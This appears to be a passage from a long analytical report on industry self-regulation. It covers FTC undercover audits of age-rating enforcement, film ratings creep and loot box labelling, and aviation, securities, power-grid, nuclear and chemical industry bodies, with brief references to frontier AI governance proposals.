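The FTC's shoppers were 13 to 16 years old. A parent took each one to a shop or theatre but stayed out of the transaction. The teenager tried to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, a DVD, an M-rated game or a CD with a "Parental Advisory" label, and then reported whether anyone had asked their age. In 2003 the FTC covered 899 theatres and shops in 39 states. In 2009 it made 1,250 visits, 250 for each type of product.

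The table gives the percentage of shoppers who succeeded. The figures up to 2009 come from the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) and the rest from later FTC announcements.

| Product | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated game | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Ticket to R-rated film | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
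| R-rated DVD | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Unrated DVD of an R-rated film | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 47 | 30 |
| CD with explicit lyrics | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

With 250 visits per product, each figure for 2009 is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way, so small changes from one round to the next mean little.

A change of method also exaggerates the improvement in games. Until 2006 the teenagers went to the nearest shop. From 2008 the FTC assigned them to chains according to market share, and for games it sent them only to large ones, which were already stricter. According to the FTC, national chains sold M-rated games to 35 per cent of the teenagers in the winter of 2005–06, while local and regional shops sold them to 63 per cent. The fairer comparison is therefore a fall from 35 to 20 per cent by 2008, which is still large.

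### Why game shops improved most

In 2000 teenagers found games and explicit music equally easy to buy. By 2012 their attempts to buy explicit music succeeded more than three times as often as their attempts to buy games, even though many of the same chains sold both. The FTC reported that in 2008 Best Buy refused to sell M-rated games to 80 per cent of teenage shoppers but refused unrated DVDs to only 17 per cent. In 2012 Target turned away all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to about half of those who tried to buy them.

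The chains had checks on game sales that they mostly lacked for other products. By 2009 all eight of the large game retailers in the survey had a policy against selling M-rated games to anyone under 17, and seven had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for photo identification. Cashiers asked 80 per cent of the teenagers buying games for their age, up from 15 per cent in 2000. Only three of the seven major DVD retailers had a similar policy. The music label did not specify an age, so shops had no obvious age limit to enforce. Kmart and Borders restricted sales of explicit music anyway, but teenagers bought it there about as easily as elsewhere, which suggests that a written policy achieves little by itself.

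The ESRB's own undercover audits probably helped keep shops strict. They cannot explain the first big improvement, because sales to minors had already fallen from 69 to 42 per cent by the time the ESRB set up its retailer council in 2006. The threat of legislation better explains that fall, since California passed its law on violent games in 2005.

Publicity may have helped too. The FTC (2007) supported self-regulation because of the First Amendment, so it relied on recommendations and on publishing each chain's results. In 2009 it singled out Toys "R" Us, which had sold M-rated games to 44 per cent of the shoppers. The FTC reported 10 per cent in the next round. These percentages come from only 18 and 31 visits, and a chain with an unusually bad result will often do better the next time anyway, but the drop is large enough that the criticism probably had some effect.

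Theatres started from a better position and improved more slowly. Results varied widely between chains. In 2009 Regal sold tickets to 17 per cent of the teenagers and Cinemark to 52 per cent. The survey counted only ticket sales, so it would have missed a teenager who bought a ticket for one film and slipped into another. The FTC (2000) had already noted that young people easily got around theatres' checks.

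### Sales the surveys missed

The shoppers visited only physical shops and theatres. In 2009 the FTC looked at six retailers' websites and found that a child could buy a gift card with cash and use it to order an M-rated game from any of them. Three of the sites asked buyers to confirm their age, but nothing stopped a child from lying. Mobile phone games were a bigger gap. The ESRB had not rated most of them, and three of the largest American phone networks gave no rating information for the games they sold.

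Film studios had also found a way around their own ratings. A studio could cut a scene to get an R, then put it back for an "unrated" DVD. In 2007, among the 12 best-selling violent films released on DVD in both versions, the unrated version outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average. A third of parents did not know that studios did this. After the FTC complained, the film association required packaging and print advertisements to give the original rating and mention the added material. It did not require studios to submit the new version for a rating, so they could still sell it unrated.

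The FTC announced the 2012 results in March 2013 and does not appear to have repeated the survey since. No public survey of similar scope seems to have replaced it. The ESRB's own audits are the closest substitute. They have some credibility because the November 2008 audit found that shops turned away 80 per cent of children, the same figure the FTC found that year and the next, although the ESRB knew at the time that the FTC was also checking.

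Audits of shops also matter less as sales move to downloads. Parental controls can replace the cashier's age check, and by 2009 Apple's phones could already block films and apps by age rating. But these controls work only if a parent turns them on, whereas the cashier at Target asked for identification without a parent having to do anything.

### Milder ratings for stronger films

Strict enforcement by cashiers is of little use if the ratings themselves have become more lenient. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content from two independent services, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that violence increased in PG and PG-13 films, sex in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. About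 79 per cent of the films included something related to smoking, but the ratings board did not cite smoking as a reason for any of their ratings.

Jack Valenti, who had created the ratings, called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had not changed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. He had a point, since the raters try to match most parents' views, and the ratings should become milder if parents become more tolerant. But a parent who remembers what PG-13 meant ten years earlier will be misled, because the symbol looks the same. The board can also use Valenti's argument to explain away almost any drift, unless somebody asks parents what they think.

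A later study, *The effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's rating system*, examined 855 of the highest-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that ratings had become more lenient about violence, with films that would once have received an R increasingly getting a PG-13, but not about explicit sex. Thompson and Yokota also found more leniency about violence. The two studies disagree about sex, possibly because the later one covered only hits and a much longer period.

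### Guns in PG-13 films

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania divided popular films into five-minute segments and counted those in which a character fires a gun and hits somebody. In *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, a PG-13 film, this happened in nine of 22 segments. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* (2017) reports that gun violence in the biggest PG-13 films more than doubled between 1985 and 2012, overtook the level in R-rated films, and stayed above it through 2015. The center had earlier found that gun violence in PG-13 films was about the same in 1985 as in films rated G and PG. PG-13 films grew from under a third of the 30 biggest hits to more than half.

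The count does not distinguish a bloodless shooting by a superhero from a realistic killing, a difference the ratings board thinks matters. Joan Graves, who then ran the board, told the Associated Press that comic-book films had brought in a less realistic violence that was "neither graphic nor brutal". She added that the criticism was not coming from parents (Coyle, 2013, *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system*). On the day she defended the board's treatment of guns, the association lowered *Philomena* to a PG-13 from the R it had originally given the film for two expletives.

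In November 2025 the board surveyed 1,502 parents, and the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports that 83 per cent agreed that the ratings were accurate. About 15 per cent had seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating, and most of these parents called the rating too soft. Parents worried more about sex than about violence, so the board's greater strictness about sex seems to match their views. Their answers on action or fantasy violence support Graves, since only 35 per cent thought it was inappropriate for a PG-13 film, but their answers on gun violence do not, since 63 per cent thought it was inappropriate.

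The association paid for this survey and had reason to want a flattering result, which makes its figure for guns especially notable. The figure is also consistent with a study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2018), in which parents of teenagers judged even scenes of justified violence more suitable for viewers aged 15 and over. The study suggested a PG-15 rating. Graves had acknowledged in 2013 that another category might evolve, but the association's 2026 report still lists the same five ratings.

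### What the labels on games leave out

The ESRB's raters do not play the games, so its labels can more easily miss something. For *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Haninger and Thompson (2004) played T-rated games and found content that the labels on the boxes did not mention. A few words on a box cannot cover everything in a long game, but parents rely on them to decide whether the game suits a particular child.

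In a 2006 FTC survey, a significant minority of parents said the ESRB could do a better job of telling them about violence, sex or profanity in some games. The FTC suggested that the ESRB find out why. The ESRB ran focus groups and a telephone survey, then began publishing a written summary of the relevant content for every game rated since July 2008. The summaries were a useful improvement, though parents had to look them up online.

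### Loot boxes

The boards designed their ratings to cover what a player sees and hears. In the 2010s many games began selling loot boxes, which players buy with real money without knowing what prize they will get. Critics compared them to gambling, and several governments considered regulating them. In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI (Pan-European Game Information), introduced a label for such games that reads "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The label did not affect a game's age rating, so a game with loot boxes could still be rated suitable for young children.

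In *Beneath the label*, the loot box researcher Leon Xiao (2023) tested how reliably the label appeared. He compared the two boards' lists and found that, of the games at least one board had labelled, 60.6 per cent lacked the other's label, mostly because the ESRB refused to label games it had rated before 2020. On what Xiao considered a fairer comparison, the figure was 16.1 per cent. He concluded that buyers could generally trust both boards' labels on new games, although he found five cases in which a board had missed the loot boxes.

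The app stores did much worse. Xiao downloaded 100 games with loot boxes from Google's store, and 71 had no label, according to *Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers for labels on games* (2023). Labels there are based on developers' own answers to the automated questionnaire. A later study, *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels*, also found compliance unsatisfactory on the Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft stores. That finding is more worrying for the boards, because the console makers had been their strongest enforcers.

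In 2023, Germany's rating body, the USK, began to consider features such as loot boxes when setting age ratings. About one in three of the affected games received a higher rating as a result, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). PEGI announced a similar change in March 2026 that took effect in June. Games with paid random items now receive a 16 by default, and some that closely resemble gambling get an 18. Craig notes in *European rating boards PEGI will now label games with lootboxes* that shops cannot legally sell such games to younger children in countries that have written PEGI's ratings into law.

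PEGI now also sets a minimum rating of 12 for games that pressure players to buy before a timer runs out. Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* (2026) explains that a publisher can lower this to 7 by blocking spending until a parent allows it. This gives publishers a commercial reason to change the game, which the 2020 label hardly did.

The new rules are a clear case of a rating body becoming stricter, but they came six years after the label and three years after Germany acted. They also apply only to newly submitted games, so many of the games children already play will keep their old ratings, even though loot boxes can earn money for years after a game's release. It is too early to know how many publishers will remove loot boxes to avoid a 16 rating.

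### Informing buyers and preventing accidents

Companies have stayed in both American rating systems, and shops and theatres became much better at turning away children too young for a film or game. The film board was less successful at rating violence consistently, where studios earn more from a milder rating. Both boards were also slow to deal with new products such as unrated DVDs, mobile games and loot boxes, which were all selling widely before anyone had settled how to rate them.

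Parents can live with such delays because most mistakes are small and reversible. A mother who discovers loot boxes in her son's game can turn off the spending or take the game away. In 2012, shops refused to sell M-rated games to 87 per cent of the teenagers who tried to buy them, which was a good result because a parent might still catch the other 13 per cent at home. The same failure rate would be bad in nuclear inspection, where there may be no second chance to find a dangerous fault.

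Outsiders can also easily find mistakes in ratings. Anyone can buy a ticket to a film and count the gunshots. Academics, players and teenagers working as undercover shoppers for the FTC uncovered most of the failures in these systems. INPO's grades are secret, so its members have to find its mistakes themselves.

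## Aviation, securities and the power grid: industry bodies joined to public authority

INPO and the ratings boards run themselves, with the government in an indirect role. Airlines, stockbrokers and power companies have tied their industry bodies more closely to the government. In aviation, the regulator helps choose the safety measures. In securities and electricity, an industry body writes rules that the law makes binding.

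### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years, and told government and industry to work on it together. They formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year. Its members include airlines, aircraft and engine makers, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and inspects airlines. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, describes the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

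CAST has one chair from government and one from industry, and each member organization sends someone senior enough to commit it to action. The team cannot order anyone to act, but it expects members to support what they have agreed. Discussions are confidential, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

The team started with the types of accident that killed the most people, such as those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. One group took ten well-documented crashes of this kind and wrote out the sequence of events in each. Wherever somebody had made a mistake or left something undone, the group proposed remedies, 106 in all, and scored them for effectiveness. Another group then considered whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick to introduce and acceptable to the public, and preferably achievable without a lengthy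 regulatory process. By October 2007 the team had adopted 65 projects on various accident types and completed 40 of them.

The approach made it easy for airlines to cooperate. The team estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Firms have little temptation to free-ride on measures that pay for themselves. But remedies that were expensive or needed a new federal rule were much less likely to be adopted.

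### Reports that the regulator agrees not to punish

Crashes are too rare to reveal most hazards, so CAST also relies on people reporting their own mistakes. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* calls voluntary reporting an important source of CAST's data.

The national reporting system grew out of a failure to share a warning, much like the one before Three Mile Island. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

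NASA has run the reporting system since 1976, because pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes and NASA had no power to punish them. It removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Many airlines have added their own programmes, in which the company, the union and the FAA jointly decide how to respond to each report. The FAA gives up some punishments in return for information, much as the NRC is lenient about violations that a plant finds through INPO.

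Aviation's system for catching dangerous patterns probably had its worst failure in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal crash investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other near the airport 15,214 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it by moving the helicopter route.

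### How much safer flying became

Matthews writes that the risk of a fatal accident in the United States had fallen by 73 per cent by 2007. This figure is an estimate of what the team's measures should have achieved, not a count of accidents. Analysts scored each past accident for severity, then judged how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident, allowing for how far airlines had carried the project out. If the past accidents had a total score of 100, the analysts thought the same hazards would now score 27. The estimate's accuracy depends on these judgements, and the team was in effect evaluating its own work.

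The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. It credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Figures like this depend on the choice of years and measure. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) found no consensus on how to measure the risk of flying. Newspapers, Boeing and the government all used different rates. CAST counts "full planeloads", so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. In its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents add up to 13.9 planeloads.

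Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. The table gives worldwide figures from an MIT study, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation and in *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024).

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

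The risk roughly halved each decade until 2007, then fell by about two-thirds in the next decade. The faster fall fits the idea that CAST helped, since other countries were adopting its measures by then. China, for example, had committed to 27 of them. But better equipment could explain much of the fall. According to AeroSafety World (2009), no aircraft with a working modern terrain-warning system had ever flown into the ground by accident. The two explanations overlap, because CAST's projects included fitting better equipment in cockpits.

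*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) calls industry consortia "key to improving safety outcomes" in both aviation and nuclear power. For aviation, the evidence better supports the more modest claim that CAST sped up an improvement already under way.

### Brokers who have to belong

The Maloney Act of 1938 let securities dealers regulate themselves under government supervision. It covered the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded shares directly with one another instead of on an exchange. Dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but the Act let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers in 1983. In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New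 York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supervising about 8,500 brokerage firms with more than 530,000 registered representatives (SEC 1996). Chief executives could not oversee an industry of that size through an annual meeting, so the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) relies on professional examiners, who review firms' records and sales practices and visit riskier firms more often. If they find violations, FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion puts it out of business. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

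The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to or delete parts of them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), which proposes a similar body for AI developers, notes that the SEC rarely edits the rules itself. The SEC can also punish the industry body. Before 1975, it could do little to a negligent one except change its rules or cancel its registration, and cancellation was so drastic that the SEC rarely acted.

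### The Nasdaq pricing scandal

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic stock market that it owned and policed. Trading there depended on market makers, firms that offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors and a source of profit for market makers. Several firms usually dealt in each share, and regulators expected competition to keep the spread narrow.

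Market makers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for many shares, market makers hardly ever used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If they had been setting prices independently, odd and even eighths should have been about equally common. Without odd eighths, the inside spread could never be less than 25 cents, though competition might have cut it to 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would then lose at least $250 to the spread, rather than perhaps $125. Christie and Schultz suggested that the market makers were tacitly colluding.

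The SEC reviewed thousands of hours of traders' recorded telephone calls and reported in 1996. Traders followed a convention of quoting a share only in even eighths of a dollar when individual dealers' buying and selling prices for it were at least 75 cents apart. About two-thirds of the 100 most traded American shares on Nasdaq fell into this group, and odd eighths made up less than 1.6 per cent of their quotes. Yet when the same firms traded the same shares on Instinet, a private system closed to ordinary investors, they used odd and even eighths almost equally, which is strong evidence that the pattern on Nasdaq was artificial.

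Nobody found a formal agreement to fix prices. The traders enforced the convention among themselves. A trader who offered the public a better price might get complaining calls from competitors, or find that they would not trade with him. Traders described the convention as an "ethic", and one who made such calls testified that they imposed "peer pressure". Nuclear executives with poor grades feel something similar at INPO's annual conference, but peer pressure enforces whatever a group values, and these traders valued wide spreads.

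The NASD had known about the problem for years. Members of its trading committee discussed the convention and the telephone calls in June 1990, decided this was an "internal" matter and left it to a trade association. Two years later a senior NASD executive recommended in a memo that the NASD protect traders from harassment when they offered better prices. The NASD's leaders received the memo but did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD publicly denied them and paid for research to discredit them. Under its agreement with one outside economist, it could pay $1,000 to block publication of unwelcome results.

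Market makers had great influence over the NASD. Member firms always had a majority on its board, and committees of members decided which firms to charge, judged the cases and ruled on applications to join. The NASD was lax about market makers that reported trades late or refused to honour their quoted prices, but much keener to pursue the firms that used its automatic system for small orders, which market makers disliked. It also had a business to protect, and its managers worried about wide spreads mainly because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange.

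The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting the findings. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and surveillance, which the SEC (1996) accepted in place of a fine. It gave outsiders a majority on its board and put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries. Committees of members lost their power to decide whom to charge, and professional hearing officers took over running the hearings. The outside majority has lasted. According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

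The SEC accepted some responsibility too. Its own 1963 study had described wide spreads, blackballing and too much friendliness among traders, and it had supervised the NASD throughout. But the scandal came out only after two academics looked at price data.

### The blackout of August 2003

Power companies' lines form a single network over much of North America, so a failure in one company's area can spread to others within seconds. After a blackout in 1965, the industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write common operating rules, which companies followed voluntarily.

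NERC's rules failed in Ohio on 14 August 2003. The utility there was FirstEnergy, which also owned Davis-Besse, still closed because of the hole in its reactor lid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that at 3:05 that afternoon the system could still have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 pieces of equipment. Then three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees that the company had not trimmed. Its alarm software had failed, so the operators did not realise how bad things were. The rules required them to make the system safe again within 30 minutes of losing a line, but they did not do so, and they did not properly warn their neighbours.

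The failure spread just after four o'clock, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. Estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

NERC identified seven violations of its rules, four by FirstEnergy and three by the regional organisations responsible for overseeing the grid, but it could not penalise anyone or make companies fix the problems its audits found. Its members had voted for vague rules, with no specific requirement to keep trees away from power lines. The task force thought these weaknesses reflected at least as much on the industry as on NERC, and its main recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

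### Binding rules for the grid

Congress did so in 2005. NERC now drafts the rules, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a rule on a particular subject, but unlike the SEC, it cannot rewrite what NERC submits. This process was still in use in March 2026, when FERC issued a final rule on a cybersecurity standard that NERC had submitted (Federal Register, 2026). NERC and six regional bodies check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

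After another blackout, in Florida in 2008, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million without admitting it had broken the rules, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*. In 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations of its security rules. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, but E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* identified it as Duke Energy, whose predecessor had supplied INPO's founding chairman. The penalty notice, quoted in Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*, said management had "passively accepted" earlier violations. Belonging to a peer group as demanding as INPO evidently did not make Duke careful in all its operations.

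Companies still break security rules more often than any others. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports more than 800 violations of five security standards in 2025, compared with 89 for the most frequently broken rule on operations and planning. The backlog of cases fell by nearly half that year. In the western states, the number of security violations that companies report themselves has risen by 50 per cent in four years, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), though this may partly reflect better internal checks. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) notes that FERC's audits in 2025 found that most companies' security procedures met the requirements.

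No blackout on the scale of 2003 has since spread across the American grid, but such blackouts were rare before the law too. The biggest failure under the new system came from a risk the rules did not yet cover. After a freeze in 2011 caused outages in Texas and the Southwest, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare better for cold weather, but nobody made this compulsory. In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri shut down plants across Texas, grid operators had to cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died.

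NERC has since written binding standards for cold weather. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, operators did not have to cut off any customers to protect the grid, NERC's chief executive told Congress (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). About a million people lost power anyway, because ice brought down local lines. The result is encouraging, though Robb acknowledges that the storm was less cold than forecast and that a worse one might have ended differently.

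NERC also has no power to make anyone build power stations, so a company can obey every reliability rule while its region runs short of power. NERC expects 13 of the 23 areas it assesses to have trouble supplying enough electricity within the next decade. Older plants are also breaking down more. NERC's measure of unplanned outages reached 9.2 per cent in 2025, having rarely exceeded 8 per cent before (Utility Dive, 2026). NERC found that the grid still performed reliably that year (American Public Power Association, 2026).

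### What legal force can replace

The 2003 blackout is good evidence that shared fate is not enough. Power companies depended heavily on one another, yet FirstEnergy failed to trim the trees near its power lines and nobody made it do so. There were too many companies for INPO's methods to work easily. ReliabilityFirst's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) counts more than 330 organisations under the rules in its region alone, and WECC lists 492 in the western United States. Members of a small group can hold each other to account by watching one another. The law gave NERC another way to hold companies to account, as it did for the NASD, which had thousands of members. Legal force can therefore largely make up for the lack of a small membership.

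Public authority is a poor substitute for a common interest in good conduct. The Nasdaq market makers shared an interest in wide spreads, which they profited from at their customers' expense. The NASD had compulsory membership, legal powers and a government supervisor, and still protected its most powerful members. The law allowed large penalties for cheating, but the market makers' influence over the NASD kept the chance of getting caught close to zero, so the penalties hardly mattered. The reforms of 1996 tried to raise that chance by taking enforcement decisions away from the members.

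Legal force also has drawbacks. A body that can fine its members has to write rules precise enough to enforce, and it may discourage members from admitting mistakes. CIO Dive notes that Duke had reported most of its 127 violations itself and still had to pay $10 million. The rise in self-reports in the West suggests that companies have not stopped making them, perhaps because they expect worse treatment if an auditor finds the problem first. INPO avoids some of these problems by leaving fines to the NRC.

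CAST avoids this problem in much the same way. It has no legal powers, but airlines and aircraft makers want fewer crashes, and the FAA can impose a rule when they will not pay for a remedy voluntarily. In aviation, as in nuclear power, the law adds to the companies' own interest in safety. That makes it easier for them to share information, but the public depends on the regulator to act when a remedy would cost the industry more than it saves.

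## Copies of INPO: the world association, chemicals and offshore oil

The world's nuclear operators, the chemical industry and the offshore oil industry each set up a body or programme to raise members' standards after disasters of their own. The nuclear operators and the oil companies used INPO as a model. The chemical companies developed their programme separately, but it also relied on pressure between firms. All three differ from INPO, and their results give some idea of which differences matter.

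### Peer reviews across borders

The world's nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Felgate (2011), in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, lists its main programmes as peer reviews, technical support, the exchange of operating experience and professional development. These are close to the four INPO settled on. Every commercial operator belongs to WANO, which has an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

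WANO had much less power over its members than INPO did. Before 2011, a station had to accept a review only once every six years, about a third as often as INPO evaluated American plants. Members also answered to different national regulators, and no international body could make up for a weak one. Meserve (2009), a former chairman of the NRC, explained in *The global nuclear safety regime* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, could inspect a plant for safety only if the country invited it, and could not recommend sanctions for poor performance. Meserve thought countries were very unlikely to accept a strong international regulator soon, so if a member ignored WANO's advice, only its own government could force it to act.

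Operators reported several hundred incidents to WANO each year, but some reactors, which WANO called "silent units", never reported any.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's preliminary simulations in 2008 had suggested that it had seriously underestimated the danger from tsunamis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the company did not follow up on them and told Japan's nuclear regulator about them only four days before the tsunami. The regulator had also failed to review the simulations.

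TEPCO also had a warning from abroad. A flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 had led European operators to protect their plants much better against extreme events. Japanese operators knew about it, and the Carnegie Endowment concluded that TEPCO could and should have upgraded Fukushima Daiichi. Unlike the warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, this one reached the people who needed it, but nobody made TEPCO act on it.

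WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what its teams told TEPCO before 2011. They probably said little about tsunamis, because the reviews concentrated on preventing accidents through good operation and did not cover the plant's basic design or the company's ability to handle a severe accident. PreventionWeb's *Nuclear industry safety body takes on lessons of Fukushima* reports that after the disaster, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, acknowledged that reviews needed to cover emergencies too.

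Reviewers might still have noticed TEPCO's way of thinking. In 2012 INPO suggested that a more questioning attitude might have helped the company deal with the tsunami and keep the reactors cool, according to the International House of Japan (2026). But INPO's own teams, which visited far more often, had missed much the same fault at Davis-Besse.

### How WANO changed

WANO set up a commission in April 2011 to work out what it should do differently. Members endorsed the resulting commitments unanimously that October, according to the Energy Industry Report (2012). Two years later WANO's new leaders told the journalist Dalrymple that reviews would take place every four years, with a follow-up visit halfway through, and would cover emergency preparedness. They also said WANO was more than doubling its staff, from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400, and required every member to have a review of its head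 office by 2018.

The head-office reviews deal most directly with what went wrong at TEPCO, because control-room staff could not have decided to build higher sea defences, however well they ran the reactors. WANO's teams now examine whether a company properly manages the design features it needs for safety, but the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) explains that they do not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. A team could presumably ask what a company had done about an alarming flood study, but could not tell it to raise the sea wall.

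WANO's chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told Dalrymple that there were no silent units left. This is encouraging, though a reactor's managers can report minor incidents and still hide an embarrassing one. In 2012 Felgate described a station whose manager had concealed an incident from the regulator and the company's head office. In a survey, only 23 per cent of the station's staff answered positively when asked whether safety was the overriding priority in their work.

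WANO's president had suggested in June 2012 that it publish its reviews. Regaldo refused, arguing that people speak differently when they know their words will become public. INPO makes the same argument, but the NRC also inspects INPO's members. Where the national regulator is weak, a confidential review may be the only demanding inspection a plant gets, and the public cannot see whether the company has acted on the findings.

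### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's response to Bhopal, began in Canada in 1985. The American trade association made it a condition of membership at the end of the decade, hoping that better conduct by its members would improve the industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

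King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how the American programme worked in its first decade. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

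Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO has never expelled a member either, but it has inspectors and the backing of the NRC.

### Did members pollute less?

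King and Lenox tested the programme using 1987 to 1996 data on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Federal law required these plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. The chemicals included both food colouring and phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, so King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A plant that emitted more than this scored badly even if its total was small.

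The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known than the rest, and to pollute more than others in the same branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some had probably joined for the reputation and then made little effort.

Later accounts make this result sound firmer than it is. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test had little statistical power because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Members did improve, and the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while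 members continued at their old pace. The study can fairly be read as finding no sign of a benefit from membership and some sign of harm.

Later research added to the evidence of harm. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They found that plants whose owners took part emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

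### Fewer accidents, more pollution

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that taking part prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Their method assumed that pressure from regulators over pollution made firms more likely to join but did not affect accidents in any other way. That is open to doubt, because a firm under pressure to stop leaks may also replace the old pipes and valves that cause accidents. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent on the same base, though even that would have saved $180 million a year.

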